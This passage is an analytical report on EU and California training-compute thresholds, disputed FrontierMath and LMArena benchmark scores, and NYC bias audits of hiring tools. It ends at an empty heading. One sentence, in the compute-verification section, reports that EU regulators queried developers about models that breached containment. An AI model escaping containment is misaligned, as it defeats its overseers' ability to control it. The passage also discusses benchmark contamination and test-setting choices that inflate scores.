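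The model must first be general-purpose. The guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, as a rough sign of this, provided that the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. But in one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose because it only transcribes speech.

Each provider calculates its own training compute. *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips long in advance, the guidelines call for an estimate before the main training run starts, and a notice can be due before the model exists. The notice should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring the total, including after release.

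California's law, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute. It must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework.

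The transparency report must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. The public can infer from a published report that the company considers the model above the compute threshold, but if there is no report, they can't tell whether the model is below the threshold or the company miscounted its compute.

### Which operations count

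Under the AI Act's recitals (the explanatory text before its articles), training compute includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment. The European Commission's online edition of the Act lists pre-training (the main run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The guidelines provide most of the remaining detail, while California's definition is only two sentences long.

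| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California law |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic training data | Counts, including data the developer threw away | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | Need not count | Not mentioned |
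| Safety tests and red-teaming | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't learn or estimate the original figure, and the model is one with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. An original developer can therefore lower the threshold for companies that modify its model by keeping its compute figure secret.

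California has no such fraction. Its total includes the original training run and any later modifications that "the developer" applies to an earlier model, but it is unclear whether the original run counts if someone else did it. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks it probably does and describes an odd result. Airbnb makes heavy use of Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, it might become a frontier developer, depending on how much compute Alibaba used to train the model, which Alibaba has not disclosed. But if the original run didn't count, companies could build products on the most capable downloadable models and escape the law.

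SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

### A model near the line

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 0.3 × 10^24. Another model of the same size generated five trillion tokens, and the company used the best tenth as part of the training text. Generating text takes only the two prediction operations per parameter per token, so this took another 1.0 × 10^24.

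| What the company counts | Total operations | Against the EU line |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| The above, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| The above, with the synthetic text it kept | 9.4 × 10^24 | Below |
| The above, with the synthetic text it discarded | 10.3 × 10^24 | Above |

If the synthetic text is private, the guidelines require the company to use the last of these counts, and it has to notify the Commission. If all of the text is publicly accessible, the company may leave out the compute used to generate it, which would put the same model below the threshold at 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

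The choice of method can matter as much. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them adds about two operations per parameter per token, which raises the main run from 9.0 × 10^24 to 12 × 10^24 operations. The company does not have to count these extra operations, but a hardware estimate will include them unless someone subtracts them.

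The guidelines also let a provider use any estimation method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. An estimate of 9.3 × 10^24 could therefore mean a true total of up to 12.1 × 10^24. The guidelines add no guard band and apply simple acceptance to the estimate, so a provider can honestly leave a model unreported even though it exceeds the threshold. California's definition doesn't mention estimation error.

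None of this changes which thresholds most models exceed. The 400-billion-parameter model, at 3.6 × 10^25, would still be above the EU's threshold and below California's even if its developer had miscounted by 30 percent in either direction.

### Contesting the EU's presumption

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and, under the guidelines, should submit benchmark results, forecasts and details of the model's design. The Commission will drop the presumption of systemic risk only if the arguments "manifestly" call it into question. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

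The best argument is probably that the model isn't among the most advanced. According to the guidelines, the capability level of the most advanced models will rise over time, but the legal threshold stays at 10^25 until someone changes it. A model at 3.6 × 10^25 might have been among the leaders when lawmakers chose the threshold and well behind them three years later. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, along with benchmark scores and anything else that affects its capabilities.

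The Commission won't remove a capable model from the class on the argument that safeguards have made it safe. Under the guidelines, safeguards are part of how a provider manages the risk. This fits the purpose of the threshold, since the Commission would have to examine the safeguards to know whether they worked, and the classification gives it a reason to do so.

If the provider wins, it must notify the Commission again when the relevant facts change substantially. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk, and the provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. California's definition provides no way to add a model below its threshold or exempt one above it.

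### Checking the figure from outside

The best evidence is in the developer's own records, which show how many chips ran, for how long, at what utilisation and on which job. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes and compute allocation. An auditor with those records could calculate the total by both formulas and investigate any large discrepancy. The records could still be incomplete, because a company could leave out a batch of synthetic data or a late round of reinforcement learning.

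Electricity use is a cruder check. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the 84-day run would use about 28 gigawatt-hours. Meter readings don't separate training from serving customers, so that much use wouldn't prove that the run took place. But much lower use could refute a claim. With 5 gigawatt-hours, the same chips running at full speed could perform at most about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

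Outsiders without such records have to estimate training compute from published parameter counts, reports of chip purchases and comparisons with similar models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles such estimates. An estimate can be precise enough to show whether a model exceeds one threshold but not another. If an outside estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 operations is reliable to within a factor of three, the true figure lies between 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26. The model is then above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but could be on either side of California's threshold of 10^26.

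Published accounts disagree about whether any model has reached California's threshold of 10^26. Brookings wrote in an explainer that none had, and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current models. But a California Legislature bill analysis quotes a statement in support of SB 53 that refers to companies that had already trained models at that scale. "Several orders of magnitude" can't be right, since any model above the EU's threshold is less than one order of magnitude below California's. Whether a particular model has crossed 10^26 is harder to establish without its developer's help.

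A regulator has a better chance than the public of checking compute figures. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU's AI Office has already sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, but these were about models that breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026), and compute figures don't seem to be in dispute.

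### Compute as a proxy for capability

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a company can know before training begins whether a model will cross it. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. The calculation also takes little effort. People can dispute which operations to count, as in the example above, but those disputes usually concern a fraction of the total, while disputes over whether a model gives "substantial help" to a weapon-maker have no such bounds.

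Most small developers also fall below the threshold. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour and the earlier H100 figures, 10^25 operations would cost about $11 million and 10^26 about $112 million. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model.

Nobody in this debate seems to think that compute measures capability well. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" but defends it as the most suitable approach for now. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but developers can also increase capability in several ways without crossing the threshold.

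One gap involves distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Curl notes that the student can rival the teacher with far less training compute, and suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute as well. Doing so would close the gap, but officials would have to trace where a student's training data came from. The EU's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher and count only the compute used to run it to produce private data.

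Distillation is a limited loophole in California for a company that trains its own teacher model. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, even if it never sells that model, and its duties concerning the teacher continue. But it would not owe a transparency report for the student model. A different company that distilled the teacher's answers into a small model of its own might have no duties at all.

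Both laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. A developer may decide late in the process to do much more of it, which weakens the claim that the total is known early. Two models with the same total can also differ in ability if one used more of it to practise difficult tasks. The formula 6 × P × D doesn't include the compute used to generate the attempts.

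Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after training. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer instead of 500, it uses about 100 times as much compute on that question and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute stays at 3.6 × 10^25. A threshold could include a typical amount of compute per answer, but the developer could then no longer know the total in advance, because users and software companies decide how long a model works, often after release.

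In all these cases, the verdict on compute can be correct while compute fails as a proxy for capability. A distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations is below the EU's threshold, and counting the operations more carefully won't show what the model can do. The usual defense is that the threshold is only a first filter. This works well for the EU, where a provider can challenge the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that the filter missed. It is weaker for California, where lawmakers narrowed SB 53 by leaving out models below the compute threshold, according to a later California State Assembly analysis.

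### Whether to move the lines

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, and critics disagree about whether it ends up too high or too low. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, halving the compute needed for the same result. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 operations three years ago would need only about 2 × 10^24 today. It would now fall below a 10^25 threshold, which is an argument for lowering the number.

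*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the opposite problem. Companies are spending more on training, and in April 2026 tens of models were about to pass a threshold based on 2023 technology. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a secondhand and rather weak source, reports that Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 FLOP had passed 30 by May. If the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, this is an argument for raising the threshold.

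Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch models with a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a weapon, it should fall over time, because the compute needed to reach that level falls every year. If it is meant to let regulators watch the leading models because nobody yet knows what they can do, it should rise with the compute used to train them. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. But a model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one comes out, so raising the threshold could end scrutiny of models that still pose risks.

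The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that amends details of a law. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported two months later that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission's November account of its scientific panel's work doesn't mention a change. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

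California's threshold was also still 10^26 in late 2026. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope, but lawmakers removed that power. Instead, the California Department of Technology must send the Legislature recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. The current threshold meets the first criterion well but the second poorly.

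## OpenAI's published FrontierMath score and its independent check

An outsider can check a benchmark score more easily than a compute figure, because anyone who has the test can run it on the released model. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath in April 2025, and its score was less than half the one OpenAI had announced four months earlier.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, unpublished problems that Epoch AI launched in November 2024. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them. In December, OpenAI presented a new reasoning model, o3, and said it had solved more than 25 percent. The company released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published a score of about 10 percent, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports.

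*OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in December that o3 got its score with "aggressive test-time compute settings". This means o3 used an unusually large amount of computation while answering each problem. The December results also included a lower-bound score that matches Epoch's 10 percent.

### Why the two scores differed

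The gap between the two scores is about four times what sampling error would typically produce, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Epoch AI's results page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more compute, different problems or a better scaffold. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, carries its notes from one step to the next and controls when it has to answer.

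The choice of problems probably explains only part of the gap. OpenAI's run may have covered 180 problems, while Epoch's covered 290. The released o3 scored 10 percent in Epoch's run, which is 29 correct answers. Even if Epoch's set included all of OpenAI's problems, and all 29 correct answers were to those problems, o3 would have scored only 16 percent on OpenAI's set, compared with the 25 percent OpenAI published.

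The model had changed too. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tested o3 in December and again after its release. According to its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers could not get as much test-time compute as the December preview had used. On ARC-AGI-1, the preview had scored 76 percent at the lower of two compute settings, and the released model scored 53 percent at its medium setting. At its high setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard. The preview and release scores aren't directly comparable, because the preview's training data had included 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

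More compute can raise a score without any change to the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the o3 preview scored 87.5 percent when it drew 1,024 samples per puzzle, which used 172 times as much compute as drawing 6.

The best comparison of scaffolds comes from a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize tested it in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games with no instructions. Astra scored 54.8 percent at high reasoning effort with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 percent at the same effort with a scaffold that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, and that run cost less than half as much. ARC Prize reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9 percent.

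So differences in the model, the compute and the scaffold could each account for much of a 15-point gap. Outsiders can't work out how much each contributed to o3's gap without access to the system that OpenAI tested in December.

### Whether the December claim was false

The claim was probably true of that system. In January 2025, the news site The Decoder quoted Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately. He said Epoch couldn't vouch for the figure until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. Epoch's April result didn't settle whether the figure was accurate, because Epoch tested the released model.

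There is also little sign that developers routinely inflate their scores. Epoch AI ran models released between 2023 and 2025 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and most of its results closely matched the developers' own figures.

But customers never got the December system. Epoch's result is good evidence that, at least under Epoch's settings, the o3 that went on sale in April 2025 does not solve 25 percent of FrontierMath. OpenAI did not explicitly claim that it did, but it used one name for both models, and someone who had seen the announcement and then paid for o3 could easily have assumed it. A buyer needs the score of the version on sale, at a setting that customers can choose.

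### OpenAI's access to the problems

Epoch AI was only partly independent of OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had both the questions and the solutions. The exception was a planned holdout set of 50 problems, for which Epoch would give OpenAI only the questions.

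Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and Epoch got that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Even when Epoch named OpenAI as its sponsor, it didn't mention that the company had access to the problems. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open.

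This is medium independence on Bogen's scale. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written consent to show the problems to a third party. Epoch published a much lower figure than OpenAI, its sponsor, which is some evidence that the money didn't buy a favourable result.

OpenAI's access matters mostly because of contamination. If a model has seen test problems in training, it may reproduce the answers instead of working them out, and its score will overstate how well it solves new problems. One check is to compare the model's results on problems whose solutions the developer has with its results on problems whose solutions the developer lacks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, a 2026 OpenAI model. Tiers 1 to 3 are the original problems, which range from hard undergraduate questions to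 early doctoral research, and Tier 4 is a harder set that Epoch added in 2025.

| Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and on Tier 4 the model did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. This evidence is reassuring but weak, because twenty problems are too few to reveal modest contamination, and OpenAI had the questions, though not the answers, for all of Tiers 1 to 3. A result for GPT-5.4 Pro also can't show how OpenAI trained o3.

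### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta had a similar dispute in the same month. LMArena is a public website that ranks models by votes from visitors, who choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for developers to download in April 2025, it advertised a high LMArena rank. But the version on LMArena was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and developers could not download it. Meta admitted promoting the scores of a different version, according to *Nobody's Perfect*, a trade-press article.

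Meta's claim is harder to defend than OpenAI's. OpenAI was previewing a model that nobody could buy yet, and it mentioned the unusual settings. Meta advertised its ranking alongside a release, when developers were deciding whether to use the version they could download. Those developers also can't check an LMArena ranking by rerunning a test, because the ranking depends on votes from thousands of people.

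### What makes a score checkable

To reproduce a score, another team needs the exact model identifier, such as "o4-mini-2025-04-16", and the reasoning effort, because a name like "o3" can refer to several systems. For open models, it also helps to know which company hosted the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises an Epoch analysis which found that the choice of host and the scaffold both had large effects on scores.

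The settings have to be public too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* prints the full prompt and links to the code. A model may run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each and use up to a million tokens per problem. After 660,000 tokens, it has to submit an answer in its next message. A wrong answer and no answer both score zero.

The number of attempts can change a score considerably. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 13 percent, in each of two runs, but it solved 8, or 17 percent, in at least one of the two. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 49 percent of the problems in the easier tiers at least once over 16 runs. A company could report any of these figures truthfully, so a reader needs to know how many attempts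 it counted.

Graders also make mistakes. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered that its software had been marking correct answers to one Tier 4 problem as wrong. GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem but received no credit, which lowered each model's score by about two percentage points.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, describes what a controlled test adds to a developer's announcement of a success. The testers choose the problems in advance and report every result, including failures. All models get the same disclosed budget and the same published scaffold, and no human helps them. Adamczewski and Bloom note that these controls don't rule out contamination, because part of a solution may already be in the mathematical literature the model trained on.

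### The revision and saturation of Tier 4

All of these precautions depend on a correct answer key. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. It corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed another 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed 7.

*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI noticed more errors in the benchmark than expected during its own testing. Epoch then used two AI models to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. Keeping the problems secret protects the benchmark from contamination, but it had also kept most outsiders from finding these errors. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, had already complained that people can hardly interpret a score when they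 can't see the problems.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed much the same. Comparing models on the old version would therefore have led to similar conclusions, but checking whether a model exceeded a fixed score could have produced a false fail. The figures of 25 and 10 percent for o3 also come from the flawed version, and both might have been higher on a corrected one.

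When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. Professors and postdoctoral researchers had written most of the problems, each based on several weeks of research, and Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, or 40 of the 41 problems that remain private. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

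In the claim "AI has solved every problem in Tier 4", a problem counts as solved if any model has ever got it right in any run, whereas "Astra scores 97.6 percent" is about one model's score. Each of the 41 problems is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a single error in the answer key could decide whether a model passes a 97 percent threshold. The original version had faults in 19 of its 50 problems, so even a model that solved everything correctly would probably have missed that threshold.

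### One success or sixteen

Two people who agree on the model, the problems and the grader can still reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about how reliably the model has to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how much this matters for tasks that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them.

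The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 groups of four. Each group contains an original prompt and three close variants, which might change the names or the layout. Kelly and colleagues at Google collected six answers to every prompt from each of 18 models and calculated how often each model would succeed under different rules.

If c of the six answers are correct, single-try accuracy is c/6. The probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

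C(c,4) / C(6,4)

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model with five correct answers out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83 percent, but the chance that all four drawn answers are correct is only 5/15, or 33 percent. For a whole group, Kelly and colleagues multiply the figures for its four prompts, which gives the probability that all 16 answers are correct. One wrong answer among the 24 that a model gives to a group therefore lowers its consistency score for that group from 100 to 33 percent, while its single-try accuracy is still 96 percent.

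The five most consistent models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single try. When all 16 answers had to be correct, they averaged 86 percent. The table shows how many of the 18 models would pass if a rule required at least 90 percent.

| What counts as success | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Models that reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer in 16 | 100% | 99.3% | 18 |
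| A correct answer on a single try | 97.8% | 91.2% | 12 |
| Sixteen correct answers in 16 | 92.4% | 63.0% | 1 |

Even the one pass in the bottom row is uncertain, since the margin of error is 4.3 points either way.

If every answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being correct, a model would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. The leading models do much better because their mistakes cluster on particular prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model gets wrong every time, and the rest comes from prompts it gets wrong only sometimes.

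The right scoring rule depends on how the model is used. A programmer who can test each suggestion and ask again may be happy with one good answer in several. A company that lets a model process invoices unsupervised needs it to be right every time, so a single-try score is too lenient a test.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so an ordinary set of simple questions would probably produce higher scores. Individual volunteers answered 91 percent of the original prompts correctly, so many would probably fail a rule that required 16 correct answers out of 16. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score by 4.4 points. They used one of Google's own models as the grader, but an Anthropic model that audited the answers marked wrong flagged only 3 percent as possibly correct.

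### What a verified score supports

Once an outsider has confirmed a score, people still have to decide what it means. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy guide, recommends asking what the claim is, what the test measured, and whether the evidence supports the claim. It distinguishes a criterion, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which they can't. A claim about a construct needs much more evidence than a claim about a criterion.

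The guide divides validity into five kinds:

- **Content validity:** the test covers all the relevant cases.
- **Criterion validity:** its results agree with an established standard.
- **Construct validity:** it measures the intended ability and not, say, skill at taking tests.
- **External validity:** the results carry over to other settings.
- **Consequential validity:** the testers have considered what happens when people act on the results.

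Salaudeen and colleagues apply these to GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65 percent. They conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Extending the claim to specialised science in general would take more evidence, such as results on open-ended questions and in other fields. They find little support for the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning ability.

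Astra's score of 97.6 percent supports the claim that, under the conditions of the test, it gives correct final answers to nearly all of 41 research-level problems. The score is weaker evidence that Astra reasons like a mathematician, because FrontierMath checks only the answer, which is often a single number. The first models to solve Tier 4 problems sometimes relied on correct assumptions that they hadn't justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models tended to look for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

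Tests of full proofs give more direct evidence. First Proof (2026), in which expert reviewers grade anonymised solutions to research problems, found in October 2026 that Astra solved 7 of 10. The reviewers judged that only 4 of its 10 solutions gave adequate credit to earlier work. On the 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Astra solved 2 with a budget of $300 per problem, and the other four models solved none. AI had settled several open problems earlier in the year, without the controls that Adamczewski and Bloom imposed, so this result isn't an upper limit on what AI can do in mathematics.

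The score supports very few conclusions about Astra's abilities outside mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's math index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software engineering index. Astra's consistency score was 74 percent on the vision tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, which include counting objects in pictures.

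## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to publish a number but sets no failing value. This problem differs from the FrontierMath dispute, in which people disagreed about whether a published number was right.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output about a person, such as a score or recommendation. The law applies when that output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in screening people for a job or promotion. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

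The number of tools the law covers depends mostly on the word "substantially". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the word to cases where an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's opinion. An employer that gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight and an interview 60 percent would generally fall outside the law.

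A tool that picks which applicants get an interview can be covered even if a person makes every final hiring decision. But software that searches for promising people who haven't applied is exempt, according to the department's question-and-answer guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

An employer with a covered tool has three duties:

- An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to build or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor, and the city doesn't approve auditors.
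- The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. The summary gives the number of applicants in each group, how they fared, where the data came from and how many people the auditor couldn't assign to a group.
- The employer must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days beforehand, including which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

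The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. For a tool that selects people, the formula is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the employer selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 50 and 40 percent. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, and the men's is 1.00.

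Some tools score applicants and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share, the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the formula. In one of the department's invented examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3 percent of men and 44.7 percent of women score above the median. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a ratio of 0.82.

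The auditor has to do this for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race, so a full audit has 23 ratios.

Using the median makes different tools easier to compare, but employers seldom use it as their cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the audit would still report 1.00 even though women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

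### The four-fifths rule

People usually compare impact ratios with 0.8, a figure from US federal guidelines on hiring procedures. Under the guidelines, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. A ratio of 0.75 can prompt an investigation, but the employer may be able to justify the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires. A ratio of 0.85 makes a legal challenge less likely but doesn't rule one out. Critics also consider the 0.8 threshold arbitrary, with no solid empirical basis.

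Federal agencies may now be less interested in the rule. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), an article on a minor news site, reports that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcement against this kind of unintended discrimination contradicts federal law. Private lawsuits are a separate risk for employers.

New York's law uses the federal formula but omits the 0.8 threshold. According to the department's guide, the law requires no specific action, whatever an audit finds. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.33, keep using the tool and still comply fully with Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other laws. The law specifies what an audit must measure and how, but for a true-false assessment of bias it would also need a threshold, a rule for deciding whether a tool passes and a consequence for failing.

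It is therefore easy to confuse three separate questions.

| Question | What settles it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Did the employer publish the required audit? | The employer's website, and whether the law covers the tool | The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
| Is every impact ratio at least 0.8? | Arithmetic | Nobody, under this law |
| Does the tool discriminate illegally? | An investigation of the tool and the job | The city's Commission on Human Rights, the EEOC or a court |

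No answer in the table determines the others. An employer that publishes nothing breaks the law even if its tool has a ratio of 1.00. But Gerchick and colleagues found news stories from 2023 that described the law as requiring companies to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias.

### One hiring decision among twenty

When a group is small, a single decision can move its ratio across 0.8. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply, and the employer hires 10 men and 8 women. The women's ratio is exactly 0.80, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer hires one fewer woman, the ratio drops to 0.70. If it gives that job to a man instead, the ratio is 7/11, or 0.64.

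Chance alone often produces such results. If a tool gave every applicant a 50 percent chance of being selected, regardless of sex, either the men's or the women's ratio would fall below 0.8 in about 46 percent of samples this small. With 200 men and 200 women, this would happen about 3 percent of the time. Small samples can also hide a real disparity. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women in the long run, the women's true ratio is 0.70. With only 20 applicants of each sex, however, the women's measured ratio would be 0.8 or higher about 37 percent of the time.

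The city's worked example has this problem. It covers more than 2,500 applicants, and the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 who applied. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

An auditor could also leave that ratio out, because the rules allow the auditor to exclude any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. Excluding it avoids publishing a nearly meaningless number but also means that the smallest groups get the least scrutiny.

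Chance is even more likely to skew at least one result when an audit has 23 ratios, just as it is when an auditor tests a model for ten capabilities at once. The department has not told auditors how to handle this, and it says in its guide that it has set no standard for statistical significance.

### How many employers published an audit

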